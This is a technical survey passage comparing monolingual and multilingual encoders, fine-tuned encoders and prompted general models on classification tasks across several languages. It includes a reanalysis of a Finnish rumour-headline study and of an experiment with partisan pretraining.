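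Latvian ModernBERT-base has the same network as mmBERT-base, so the two provide a second comparison between training on one language and training on 1,833. The monolingual model led by about five to seven points on grammaticality, names and question answering, but by only 0.8 on sentiment, which is within the variation between runs. The sentiment texts are tweets about food and drink, and annotators agreed on only 70% of them, which probably limits how large a lead any model can have.

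Znotins first tried EuroEval's default settings, which use a single learning rate for all models and stop training after two checks without improvement. The model rankings were unstable, so Znotins searched for a learning rate for each model and raised the limit to five checks. The Finnish team made nearly the same changes. Small differences in rankings based on the default settings are therefore weak evidence that one model is better, at least for encoders with about 1,000 labelled examples.

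### Monolingual models for 45 languages

The European project HPLT has made it possible to check many more languages. Its third web collection contains 73 billion tokens of Finnish and 3.2 billion of Basque. Reviewers who read a sample of the Finnish documents estimated that 15 to 20% contained unwanted material such as menus and cut-off text, and that 7 to 11% read unnaturally, for example because they were obviously machine-translated. Oepen and colleagues used the collection to pretrain monolingual encoders for nearly 60 languages, as well as 57 encoder–decoders, which add a component that generates text.

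The encoders' results on grammar fit the Finnish findings, although none of the tests was document classification. In parsing, the new monolingual encoder beat mBERT, XLM-R and mmBERT in 38 of the 45 languages with scores, usually by less than a point. Finnish was one of the clearer cases, with 94.0% compared with 93.1% for mmBERT. The monolingual encoders lost to at least one multilingual model in Chinese, Arabic, Icelandic and Galician, among others, so the amount of text available in a language does not predict the exceptions.

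The results for finding names were nearly the opposite. The new monolingual encoder beat all three multilingual models in only 13 of 48 languages, and Finnish was not one of them. This agrees with the earlier Finnish and Basque experiments, in which mBERT's strongest task was finding names.

The 57 encoder–decoders averaged 90.5% on names, while Google's multilingual mT5 averaged 78.8%. The gap is misleading because mT5's average includes scores of 1.8% in Finnish and 4% in Luxembourgish. Scores that low suggest that fine-tuning failed, not that mT5 had too little Finnish text in its training data.

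### Starting from scratch or from a multilingual model

All the monolingual models in this comparison started from random parameters. A developer with little text can instead take a multilingual model and continue its pretraining in one language. *Sub-1B Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Urbizu, Corral and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods for Basque, using models with up to a billion parameters. Continued pretraining gave substantially better results on 12 language tasks. The researchers recommended it especially for languages with less than a billion words of text. On writing tasks such as summarising, results were also better if the original model had already been trained on some Basque.

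These models generate text, so the result does not directly apply to encoders. With 467 million tokens of Maltese, the encoder trained from scratch did as well as the one initialized from mBERT. But mBERT had not been trained on Maltese and was a weaker starting point than the multilingual models now available. For a standard-sized encoder, a few hundred million words may already be enough for both methods to work, and it is practical for a developer to try both.

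With much less text than that, continued pretraining is the safer choice. Continued pretraining on the tiny Maltese Wikipedia improved mBERT's parsing, while a model trained from scratch on the same text parsed worse than the original mBERT. Finnish has tens of billions of tokens, so developers can use either method for general-purpose models. Finnish text is still scarce in specialised fields such as medicine, so the Finnish ModernBERT team also released versions of its models that others can pretrain further.

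## Fine-tuned encoders against prompted general models

Large general models such as GPT-5 can classify text without fine-tuning. A developer describes the categories in a prompt, and the model answers with a label. The amount of text in a language could therefore matter less, since nobody needs to pretrain an encoder for it. In a 2025 comparison on South Slavic languages, the two best prompted models ranked slightly above fine-tuned encoders. The encoders still beat most prompted models at sorting texts by topic and genre, and they were much faster.

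### Four tasks in South Slavic languages

*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) tested nine general models and four existing encoders, using one encoder for each task. The texts were in Bosnian, Croatian, Macedonian, Serbian, Slovenian and English, though not every task covered every language.

| Task | Categories | Test texts per language | Encoder's training examples | Who labelled them |
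|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences from parliament | 3 | 190 to 2,600 | 13,000 | people |
| Genre of web pages | 8 | 80 to 272 | 1,772 | people |
| Topic of news articles | 17 | 282 to 291 | 15,000 | a general model |
| Topic of parliamentary speeches | 22 | 824 to 876 | about 30,000 | GPT-4o |

All four encoders are versions of the multilingual XLM-R. The versions used for the two parliamentary tasks had further pretraining on 1.72 billion words of debates in 30 languages. The study includes no encoder pretrained only on one South Slavic language, so it cannot show what a larger Croatian corpus, for example, would add.

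The general models received a description of the task and the labels but no examples, which is called zero-shot prompting. The table gives each model's average rank, where 1 is best and 10 is worst.

| Model | South Slavic (11 test sets) | English (3) | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.55 | 1.33 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o | 2.45 | 2.00 | 2.36 |
| Fine-tuned encoders | 2.82 | 4.67 | 3.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.55 | 3.33 | 3.50 |
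| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 5.45 | 5.00 | 5.36 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 5.73 | 5.67 | 5.71 |
| LLaMA 3.3 (70 billion) | 5.82 | 6.67 | 6.00 |
| Qwen 3 (32 billion) | 7.55 | 7.00 | 7.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.73 | 9.00 | 8.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (14 billion) | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The encoders seem to do better in South Slavic languages than in English, but the two columns cover different mixtures of tasks, with no news test in English. The South Slavic genre tests had only 80 texts per language, and they were easier than the English one because the annotators had left out difficult pages.

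Prompting worked best on sentiment, where only GPT-3.5 Turbo and the DeepSeek model did consistently worse than the encoder, even though the encoder was trained on 13,000 labelled sentences. On genre and topic, the encoders beat most of the general models. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues suggest that a general model can apply a broad notion like sentiment from a short description, while topic and genre labels follow specific guidelines that an encoder learns from examples.

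That explanation is less convincing for topics than for genres. GPT-4o was prompted to label the 30,000 parliamentary speeches, so the encoder learned GPT-4o's interpretation of the guidelines. The encoder's high score shows that a small model trained on a large model's labels can do nearly as well as the best large models.

Another possible explanation for the sentiment result is that some general models saw the test sentences and their labels in pretraining. The sentiment test sets are public, while the researchers share the others only on request.

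The newest model in the comparison was GPT-5, from August 2025. Stronger models released since then may well score higher, but GPT-5 did not beat the year-older GPT-4o on every test. Disagreement between annotators probably limits what any model can score. On the parliamentary tasks, their agreement was between 0.53 and 0.68, where 1 is perfect and about 0.67 is the usual threshold for reliable labels. Kuzman Pungeršek and Ljubešić (2026), in *CLASSLA LLM Evaluation Dashboard for South Slavic Languages*, announced a public website with the results, which the team set up to track new models.

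### A small gap between English and South Slavic

The two parliamentary tasks used the same method in English and the South Slavic languages, so they give some idea of how much worse a general model performs in a language when it was trained on less text in that language. Macro-F1 was 2 to 7 points lower in the South Slavic languages on sentiment and 3 to 10 points lower on topics. For GPT-5, it was 2 points lower on sentiment and 5 points lower on topics.

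LLaMA 3.3 lost only 5 and 7 points, although none of the eight languages Meta lists as supported is South Slavic. Its pretraining data must have included some text in these languages or close relatives. Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian are so similar that a model can learn much of one from the others, so these results may not hold for a more isolated language such as Basque.

Part of the gap may come from class balance rather than language. Positive sentences make up 27% of the English sentiment test but only 15 to 18% of the other tests, and macro-F1 tends to be lower when a class is rare.

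### Speed, cost and invalid labels

The encoder took 0.02 seconds per parliamentary speech, most general models took 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, and GPT-5 took 5.5 seconds. These times make most general models 30 to 70 times slower than the encoder, but the paper describes them as three to seven times slower. One of the figures must be wrong, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point.

At the published speeds, the encoder would classify a million speeches in less than six hours, while GPT-5 would take about two months if it processed them one at a time. Developers can shorten that time by sending GPT-5 many requests at once, but the cost stays the same. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that fine-tuned encoders were often more accurate than prompted models, and that their cost and response time were 10 to 100 times lower.

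A smaller general model is cheaper to run but usually less accurate. *RoIt-XMASA* (2026) tested models with about 8 billion parameters on classifying the sentiment of Romanian and Italian reviews. With five examples in the prompt, the best had an F1 of 58.4%, compared with 66.2% for the best fine-tuned version of XLM-R.

General models also sometimes answer with a label that is not one of the given categories. The DeepSeek model did this for 8% of the news articles and 4% of the web pages. The rate was below 1% for LLaMA, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. An encoder cannot make this mistake, because its last layer only assigns probabilities to the given categories.

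### What EuroEval compares in Finnish

EuroEval, the benchmark behind the Finnish ModernBERT scores, ranks encoders and general models together. By March 2026 it covered 18 European languages, according to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026). It fine-tunes encoders on about a thousand examples per task but gives general models no more than a few, in the prompt. This comparison is fair for a developer who has a thousand labelled texts and could use either method, but it is less useful for predicting how an encoder would perform with only twenty.

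On Finnish sentiment, the score for prompted models to match is FinBERT's macro-F1 of 95.1% after fine-tuning, from November 2025.

In *FIN-bench-v2*, Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025) tested four general models on Finnish sentiment data from the same collection, ScandiSent. All four scored above 92% without any examples. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks use different measures and possibly different samples, but it suggests that FinBERT fine-tuned on a thousand labels is at most about three points better. As in the South Slavic study, developers seem able to classify sentiment without training data.

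### How FIN-bench-v2 chose its tasks

The first FIN-bench came out in 2023 with FinGPT, a family of Finnish models that generate text. For the new version, the Turku researchers wanted tasks that could show whether a model was improving during pretraining. They trained four models with 2.15 billion parameters on different Finnish collections and a fifth on English, then tested them repeatedly along the way. A task had to meet four conditions:

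1. Scores generally rise during training. Spearman's correlation between the training step and the score must be at least 0.5.
2. The final scores stand out from random variation. If *S* is the median of the last five scores, *σ* their standard deviation and *B* the score expected from guessing, then (*S* − *B*) / *σ* must be above 3.
3. At least one model beats guessing.
4. The ranking of the models stays stable. Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of models and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (unchanged), must average at least 0.7 between successive tests.

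Three classification tasks passed: sentiment, emotion and topic (SIB-200). Only the sentiment texts were originally written in Finnish; the rest are translations.

The grammaticality task, ScaLA, failed the selection even with up to five examples in the prompt, as did a task on recognising the purpose of a request. In EuroEval, fine-tuned encoders get clearly different scores on ScaLA, so the task may be useful for comparing encoders but not for comparing small prompted models. It might still work for larger prompted models, because the selection relied on models with about 2 billion parameters.

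The four larger models were Google's Gemma 3 27B, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and two models from the Finnish-focused LumiOpen project, Poro 34B Chat and Llama Poro 2 70B. Kytöniemi and colleagues tested them in 2025, and newer models have appeared since. Gemma was the most consistent across the test suite, so a focus on Finnish did not guarantee better results. The sentiment scores were too close to the maximum to separate the models well.

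The question format also affected the scores. Models either rated each answer as a continuation of the text or chose from options listed in the prompt. Listing the options improved three of the four models' scores on emotions, but it lowered Poro 34B's score on a test of analogies from 87% to 53%. On one reading test, the average across models ranged from 37% to 57% with small changes in the prompt's wording, so someone who tries only one prompt could easily misjudge a model.

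### Eight to 64 labelled examples

A developer with a few dozen labelled texts can use SetFit, which Salmela tested, as an alternative to prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. SetFit gets more training material from each label by comparing texts in pairs. Two articles about politics form a positive pair, and an article about politics and one about sport form a negative pair. SetFit first trains a sentence encoder to give similar numbers to the texts in a positive pair and different numbers to those in a negative pair, then trains a simple classifier on those numbers.

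Ten topics with eight examples each give 80 texts and 3,160 possible pairs. With 64 examples each, there are 204,480 pairs, so training time rises quickly as labelled examples are added.

The table gives micro-F1 in per cent for the Finnish sentence encoder built from FinBERT. The last column gives the scores Salmela cites for FinBERT itself after fine-tuning on a full training set.

| Task | 8 per label | 16 | 32 | 64 | FinBERT, full set |
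|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (10 labels) | 75 | 83 | 85 | 86 | 92 |
| Forum topic (10 labels) | 54 | 70 | 73 | 74 | 82 |
| Register of web pages (39 labels) | 46 | 50 | 51 | 53 | 78 |
| Toxicity (7 labels) | 36 | 35 | 44 | 53 | 66 |

For topic classification, most of the gain comes from the first 16 examples per label. But SetFit may not need many fewer labels than ordinary fine-tuning. In the 2019 experiments, FinBERT fine-tuned on 100 examples per topic scored 87.9% on news and 75.7% on forum posts, about two points more than SetFit scored with 64. Salmela did not test this directly by fine-tuning FinBERT on the same small samples.

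SetFit did much worse on register and toxicity, where a text can have several labels at once. Overlapping labels make it harder to separate the categories by comparing pairs of texts. Some registers also had fewer than 32 examples in the whole dataset.

The toxicity data are machine-translated comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. With 64 examples per label, the Finnish model had an F1 of 71% on harmless comments but only 2% on attacks on someone's identity and 4% on threats, which is too low for a moderator to use it to find threats.

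SetFit's main attraction is that it needs little computing power. With 16 examples per toxicity label, training took one to two minutes for two of the multilingual models, though on a supercomputer. The Finnish encoder takes up half a gigabyte, so it can run on an ordinary computer. But prompting may be more accurate. Salmela cites a Polish benchmark in which SetFit came second among methods that use few labels, well behind GPT-3.5 with examples in the prompt.

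### Luxembourgish, with far less text

Luxembourgish has much less text than Finnish or Croatian, so it is a harder test for general models. *ltzGLUE* (2026) compared fine-tuned encoders with prompted general models on a new set of Luxembourgish tasks. The encoders did better on tasks with a more complex structure. Prompted models were competitive on only a few tasks, mainly topic classification and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

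The prompted models' answers also varied a lot between runs and between wordings of the prompt. The benchmark's developers concluded that prompting alone was not a reliable substitute for fine-tuning in a language with so few resources. They had used general models to help annotate the data, which, if anything, should have favoured prompting.

Prompted models did well at topic classification in Luxembourgish but relatively poorly in the South Slavic languages. This could be because the label schemes differed. *ltzGLUE* describes its topic task as coarse, whereas the South Slavic tasks had 17 and 22 topics with their own guidelines. Similarly, in a review of earlier studies, *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports that prompted models come close to fine-tuned ones on simple sentiment but fall behind when the emotion labels are more detailed.

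### When a small encoder is still worth building

Prompting is the better starting point for a developer with few labels, familiar categories and a few thousand texts to classify. Sorting customer reviews into positive and negative, for example, hardly justifies fine-tuning an encoder, let alone pretraining one.

An encoder is the better choice when there are millions of texts to classify, because the saving on each one adds up. It is also likely to be better when the developer has thousands of labelled examples, or when the categories follow rules that are hard to put in a short prompt. Both conditions apply to a library with its own subject headings, which can use its existing catalogue as training data.

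An encoder is better for privacy than models available only through a company's servers, such as GPT-5. A hospital could also run Gemma on its own machines, but Gemma needs much more powerful hardware than an encoder and ranked below the encoders in the South Slavic study. A model on the developer's own machines also stays the same until the developer changes it, so others can repeat the results.

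The two methods also work well together, as the South Slavic topic classifiers show. A general model labels the training texts, and the developer fine-tunes an encoder on those labels to process the remaining texts. This suits a language with few annotators. On a sample of parliamentary speeches, GPT-4o agreed with three human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. People still need to label a test set, because the encoder can learn the general model's mistakes.

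Fine-tuning an encoder on labels from a general model replaces most of the manual labelling but not the pretraining. The encoder still has to learn the language from raw text, so the size and source of the pretraining corpus matter even when the general model supplies every training label.

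## Finnish rumour headlines: did the classifiers inherit their sources' bias?

The source of a pretraining corpus might affect which mistakes a classifier makes, as well as how many. In 2021, Hämäläinen and colleagues found that FinBERT was better at recognising rumours in the news, while mBERT was better at recognising factual headlines. They concluded that each model reflected its pretraining text, since FinBERT's included a forum full of rumours and mBERT's was an encyclopedia. But mBERT also labelled too many headlines factual, which is a simpler explanation and fits the scores at least as well. A network with no pretraining made the same error.

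### Headlines sorted by a news aggregator

The headlines come from Ampparit, a Finnish website that lists stories from more than 250 media sources. The researchers labelled 1,511 headlines from its rumour category as rumours and 2,385 from its category for news from Finland as factual. The labels therefore depend on the website's sorting, not on a fact-check of each claim. One of the rumours says that people who wear glasses may be less likely to catch the coronavirus, while one of the factual headlines says that a bus trip led to 64 infections.

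The researchers shuffled the 3,896 headlines and used 2,726 for training, 585 for validation and 585 for testing. They fine-tuned FinBERT and mBERT for three passes over the training headlines. They also trained two LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. For this they used translation software, which treated each label as the translation of its headline. One LSTM learned only from the labelled headlines. The other started with word2vec vectors, which represent each word as a list of 100 numbers and had already been trained on Finnish web pages.

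| Model | All headlines | Factual | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 94.3 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| mBERT | 91.8 | 97.2 | 83.3 |
| LSTM | 84.9 | 93.2 | 71.8 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 71.6 | 94.4 | 35.6 |

The table gives the percentage of headlines that each model labelled correctly, so the last two columns show recall.

### The case for inherited bias

Each BERT model did better than the other on the kind of headline that seems closer to its pretraining text, which suggests that FinBERT isn't simply the better model. Hämäläinen and colleagues pointed out that mBERT learned its Finnish from Wikipedia. FinBERT learned much of its Finnish from Suomi24, a forum they called "notorious for misinformation".

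The argument is strongest if it is about writing style. Both models date from 2019 or earlier, so neither could have learned from pretraining whether a claim about the coronavirus pandemic was true. But a model trained on millions of forum posts may have learned how people pass on gossip, which could help it identify rumours after fine-tuning. A model trained on an encyclopedia might be better at recognising the dry, specific wording of a factual report. FinBERT's developers gave much the same reasoning in 2019 to explain its large lead on forum posts.

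FinBERT's developers had concluded that multilingual models fall short in languages like Finnish. Hämäläinen and colleagues presented their result as evidence against that conclusion, but their overall scores are consistent with it. FinBERT mislabelled about 33 of the 585 test headlines and mBERT about 48.

### Counting the errors

The test set has 358 factual headlines and 227 rumours. Multiplying these numbers by each model's published recalls gives how many headlines it classified correctly in each category, to within about one headline.

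| Model | Factual, labelled factual | Factual, labelled rumour | Rumour, labelled rumour | Rumour, labelled factual | Share labelled factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 334 | 24 | 218 | 9 | 59% |
| mBERT | 348 | 10 | 189 | 38 | 66% |
| LSTM | 334 | 24 | 163 | 64 | 68% |
| LSTM with word2vec | 338 | 20 | 81 | 146 | 83% |

Of the headlines, 61% are factual. mBERT labelled 386 as factual, 28 more than the true number, which helped it find nearly all the factual ones.

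mBERT's recall of 97.2% doesn't mean that its "factual" label was reliable. The next table shows each model's precision (how often it was right when it used a label) and F1.

| Model | Precision, factual | Precision, rumour | F1, factual | F1, rumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 97.4 | 90.1 | 95.3 | 93.0 |
| mBERT | 90.2 | 95.0 | 93.5 | 88.7 |
| LSTM | 83.9 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 78.7 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 69.8 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 49.4 |

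When mBERT labelled a headline factual, it was wrong about one time in ten, compared with about one in forty for FinBERT. mBERT was more reliable when it labelled a headline a rumour, because it used that label less often. Judged by precision, then, FinBERT was better on factual headlines and mBERT on rumours, the reverse of what the researchers concluded. FinBERT had the higher F1 for both classes.

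The researchers suggested using such a classifier to flag possible rumours for people to check. On the test set, FinBERT would flag 242 headlines and miss 9 rumours, while mBERT would flag 199 and miss 38. The choice between them is less obvious when rumours are rare. If 50 headlines in 1,000 were rumours and each model's recall for both classes stayed the same, FinBERT would flag about 48 rumours and 64 factual headlines, while mBERT would flag about 42 rumours and 27 factual headlines.

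### Separating skill from the cut-off

A two-class BERT classifier gives each headline a probability of being a rumour and labels it a rumour if that probability is above 50%. Lowering this cut-off catches more rumours but also mislabels more factual headlines. Two models can therefore differ in recall because one is better at telling the classes apart, or because one gives headlines lower rumour probabilities overall.

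Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, offers a rough way to separate the two. It assumes that each model's scores for factual headlines and for rumours follow two bell curves of equal width. If *F* is the recall for factual headlines, *R* is the recall for rumours and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, then

*d* = *z*(*F*) + *z*(*R*)

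*b* = [*z*(*F*) − *z*(*R*)] / 2

Here *d* is the distance between the two curves, so a higher value means the model separates the classes better. *b* measures the model's bias, which is positive towards "factual" and negative towards "rumour".

| Model | Separation *d* | Lean *b* |
|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 3.25 | −0.13 |
| mBERT | 2.88 | 0.47 |
| LSTM | 2.08 | 0.46 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 1.22 | 0.98 |

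On these assumptions, FinBERT separated the classes best. If mBERT had FinBERT's lean, it would recognise about 90.5% of factual headlines and 94.1% of rumours, less than FinBERT on both. If FinBERT had mBERT's lean, it would recognise about 98.2% of factual headlines and 87.5% of rumours, more than mBERT on both. The real scores may not follow bell curves, so these percentages only illustrate how a model that separates the classes better can still have lower recall for one of them.

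The plain LSTM leaned towards "factual" as much as mBERT did. It had no pretraining text to inherit a bias from, so its lean must have come from the labelled headlines or the training method. The most obvious cause is that 61% of the training headlines were factual. The same imbalance could explain mBERT's lean without any contribution from Wikipedia.

FinBERT leaned slightly the other way, mislabelling 24 factual headlines and only 9 rumours. Class sizes do not explain this. The forum text might, but the difference could also be due to chance in a single training run.

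### How much of FinBERT's text was forum gossip?

Hämäläinen and colleagues wrote that 33% of FinBERT's training data came from Suomi24, 60% from Common Crawl and 7% from news. These shares match those in the 13.5 billion tokens that Virtanen and colleagues collected, before they cleaned the text and balanced the sources. Forum, web and news text had roughly equal shares in the training examples.

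The forum figure is therefore about right, but the news figure is far too low. About a third of FinBERT's training examples came from a news agency and the national broadcaster, whose writing is probably closer to the factual headlines than an encyclopedia is. The web text also included the Finnish Wikipedia, so FinBERT was trained on the same encyclopedia as mBERT and on a great deal of news. If training on factual prose raised recall for factual headlines, FinBERT should have done at least as well as mBERT.

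The researchers also did not measure how much of Suomi24 consists of rumours. The forum covers many subjects and styles, and FinBERT's developers had filtered out the posts that looked least like proper Finnish. This may have removed some of the worst gossip, although they were filtering for grammar rather than truth.

Gouliev, Wang and Waters (2025) give the same kind of explanation in *PolyTruth*, which compares multilingual models on true and false statements in more than 25 languages. XLM-R labelled 85.4% of the statements correctly and mBERT 79.3%. The researchers suggested that XLM-R's web text had probably exposed it to more informal and misleading content than mBERT's Wikipedia text. They did not test this, and the version of XLM-R they used has more than twice as many parameters as mBERT.

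It is also unclear what the models learned from the *PolyTruth* labels. The false statements came from fact-checkers, but Gouliev and colleagues generated most of the true ones with an OpenAI model. Five of the six true statements they print as examples contain an outright denial, such as the Spanish for "no such ban exists". A classifier could therefore get many answers right by recognising denials or machine-written prose.

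### Word vectors that halved the recall for rumours

Hämäläinen and colleagues expected the word2vec vectors to improve the LSTM because several earlier studies had found that pretrained vectors help such networks. Instead, the vectors halved its recall for rumours, so the researchers looked for the cause in the vocabulary. Of the 17,729 distinct words and other tokens in the training and validation headlines, 5,937 (33%) had no pretrained vector.

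Finnish words have many forms, so some of the words missing from the word2vec vocabulary could have been other forms of words it contained. To check, the researchers reduced every word to its dictionary form. Of the 10,807 dictionary forms in the headlines, 2,342 (21.7%) were still missing, so endings account for only part of the problem. The researchers concluded that the web text used to train the vectors came from too different a domain from the headlines.

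Missing words can't easily explain why the pretrained vectors did harm. The plain LSTM had to learn every word's vector from the headlines. If the second LSTM treated the missing words in the same way, it should have handled them no worse and started with more information about the rest. The count also gives a word that occurs once the same weight as one that occurs hundreds of times, so the missing third of the vocabulary probably made up much less than a third of the running text.

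Inherited bias does not easily explain this result. This LSTM's vectors came from web pages, not an encyclopedia, yet it leaned towards "factual" more strongly than any other model in the study. It was also the worst at separating the two classes, so it may have defaulted to "factual" because that label was more common.

### One training run per model

The researchers reported one result for each model. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the starting weights of the new layer and the order of the examples. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that these choices alone could change the scores considerably, especially with small training sets.

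*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points between runs of the standard-sized English BERT. If the Finnish runs varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. FinBERT's overall lead of 2.5 points is more than twice that, so it is probably not just luck. But mBERT may vary more, as it did when FinBERT's developers fine-tuned it on 1,000 forum posts.

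Recall for a single class can change even when accuracy doesn't. If another run of mBERT labelled 20 more headlines as rumours, ten of them correctly, its accuracy would stay at 91.8%. But its recall would fall from 97.2% to 94.4% for factual headlines and rise from 83.3% to 87.7% for rumours. Du and Nguyen (2023) warned about such hidden variation in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*. In their extreme example, two models have the same accuracy but disagree on every item, because each is right about a different half of the test set.

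The training schedule may have made the results less stable. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 500 steps, a common precaution called warm-up. The paper does not give the batch size, but with 16 headlines per batch, three passes over the training set would take only 513 steps. With 32, they would take 258, and training would end before the learning rate reached its maximum. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, runs failed because they had too few effective updates. Both Finnish scores are far too high for a failed run, but a short schedule could still have left mBERT leaning more towards the common class.

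### Rumours, or particular outlets and subjects?

Even a perfect score on these headlines would not prove that a model recognises rumours. All the factual headlines are about news from Finland, while the rumours come from a category defined differently. If many of the rumours concern foreign celebrities or health, for instance, a classifier can do well by recognising the subject. Hämäläinen and colleagues acknowledged that the models had no access to facts about the world and must have relied on systematic differences in wording and style.

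The classifiers may also have used the outlet as a shortcut. The researchers split the headlines at random, so the same outlet, and possibly the same story, could appear in both training and test data. If an outlet supplied mostly rumours and its headlines had a recognisable style, a classifier could use that style to predict that a headline was a rumour.

*Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) showed how large source bias can be in English. Each article was labelled with its outlet's reliability rating. Using headlines alone, RoBERTa classified 85.2% of articles correctly when the split was random, but only 70.4% on average when the test articles came from outlets it had not seen in training. The researchers then shuffled the ratings among outlets, so the labels no longer reflected reliability. With a random split of the articles, RoBERTa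 still scored 74.4% from headlines and 95.0% when it could also use the article text, which it could only have done by learning which outlets had which label.

The Finnish labels belong to stories rather than outlets, so the effect may be smaller. The stories' subjects could matter more. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined a popular English collection of real and fake news in which the subject field alone identifies every fake article. After Verma removed that field, all duplicates, and the name of the news agency that supplied the real articles, a simple word-based classifier still had an F1 of 98.1%, because the two groups differed so much in editorial style.

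Verma also trained classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others, and separated skill from the effect of the cut-off more thoroughly than the published Finnish scores allow. On new subjects, the word-based classifier's F1 fell from 99.1% to 80.7%. When Verma restored the original proportions of real and fake articles in the test set, F1 rose to 94.3%, so most of the drop came from the change in class sizes and a badly placed cut-off, and the rest from a loss of skill. A small pretrained model, DistilBERT, did better than the word-based classifier on familiar subjects and much worse on new ones. On a separate collection of fact-checked claims, none of the models did better than always choosing the most common label.

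Reliability classifiers can work on new outlets. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) tested a small model that combines text with information about genre, topic and persuasion techniques. The model did about as well on unseen outlets as on a random split, but worse on outlets with unfamiliar political views. Without a similar test in Finnish, we can't tell how much of FinBERT's 94.3% depends on familiar outlets and subjects.

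### How to find out

No later published study appears to have used the Finnish headlines to test the explanation. In September 2021, a few months after the rumour study came out, *The Current State of Finnish NLP* (Hämäläinen and Alnajjar, 2021) still listed fake news detection among the tasks that no one had researched in Finnish.

A first test could use the headlines, exact splits, trained models and BERT fine-tuning scripts that Hämäläinen, Alnajjar and colleagues (2021) made freely available with *Finnish Rumor Detection Dataset and Models*. Running the two BERT models on the test headlines, recording the probabilities and comparing the models at every possible cut-off would replace the bell-curve estimate with a direct measurement. If FinBERT recognised more rumours than mBERT whenever both had the same recall for factual headlines, mBERT's apparent strength would be due to its cut-off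 alone.

A second test would reverse the class proportions by fine-tuning both models on all 1,057 training rumours and only 669 of the factual headlines. Researchers would need perhaps 20 runs of each model to average out random variation. If mBERT then leaned towards "rumour", its original lean would have come from the balance of labels. If it still favoured "factual", Wikipedia would become a more plausible cause, although mBERT's vocabulary and its other 103 languages would remain possible too.

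To rule those out, researchers would have to pretrain new Finnish models that differ only in their pretraining text, for example one on Wikipedia, one on news and one on Suomi24. They would have to pretrain each more than once, then fine-tune every model on the same headlines, with equal numbers of rumours and factual reports on the same subjects.

The test headlines should come from outlets absent from the training set. *FrenchNews-7* (2026), for example, tests news topic classification on 2,100 articles from four unseen French outlets. It also reports confidence intervals and found that the largest outlet in the training data had not distorted the results.

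If the forum model consistently gave factual headlines higher rumour scores than the Wikipedia model did, that would be good evidence of inherited bias. Researchers working on English have come closer to running this experiment by pretraining models on deliberately partisan text.

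## Classifiers pretrained on partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether English classifiers inherit bias from their pretraining text. They gave copies of one model extra pretraining on left-leaning or right-leaning text, then fine-tuned every copy on the same labels. The copies detected hate speech almost equally well overall. On texts about any one group, their accuracy usually differed by one or two points.

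### Left, centre and right versions of one model

The team continued RoBERTa's pretraining on six corpora. Three consisted of news articles, which the team sorted into left, centre and right using ratings from AllSides, a website that classifies American news outlets. The other three consisted of posts from Reddit, a site of many separate forums. The left and right posts came from forums that earlier researchers had listed as left-leaning or right-leaning, and the centre posts came from forums that are not about politics. The team removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful, to avoid creating hateful models.

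Feng and colleagues measured each model's politics with the political compass test, a questionnaire with 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed." It gives an economic score from left to right and a social score from liberal to conservative, both between −10 and 10. Because RoBERTa can fill gaps but cannot answer questions, the team followed each statement with "I ___ with this statement" and took the ten most probable words for the gap. They added up the probabilities of words like "agree" and "support", and separately those of words like "disagree" and "oppose". The larger total determined the answer, and a difference of more than 0.3 counted as strong agreement or disagreement.

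The extra pretraining generally moved the models in the expected direction. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64. News had more effect on the economic score, changing it by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit. Training for longer and on more partisan text did not push the models to the extremes.

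However, a model's questionnaire score may be a poor guide to how a classifier built from it behaves. *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing*, a doctoral thesis, found that the most common measure of bias in pretrained models did not predict bias in the classifiers built from them. The experiment's fine-tuning results are therefore more important than its questionnaire scores.

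### Small differences overall

The researchers fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and its four left-leaning and right-leaning versions, but not the centre ones. They used two versions of a hate speech dataset and 29,556 news texts labelled as true or as misinformation. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average recall across the two classes, in per cent.

| Extra pretraining | Hate speech, version 1 | Hate speech, version 2 | Misinformation |
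|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 90.3 | 88.8 |
| Left-leaning news | 88.8 | 90.2 | 88.6 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.8 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.5 | 89.3 | 86.5 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.3 | 89.9 | 86.0 |

On hate speech, no version was more than a point worse than the original. The effect was larger on misinformation, where the model trained on right-leaning Reddit posts made about a quarter more errors than the original. The standard deviations were at most 0.7 points, so this increase was not luck in fine-tuning. But the team seems to have pretrained only one model per corpus, and left-leaning and right-leaning forums differ in subjects and style as well as politics. Without a fine-tuned centre version, it is also hard to tell how much of the increase came from the slant and how much from extra training on forum posts in general.

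### False alarms about minorities

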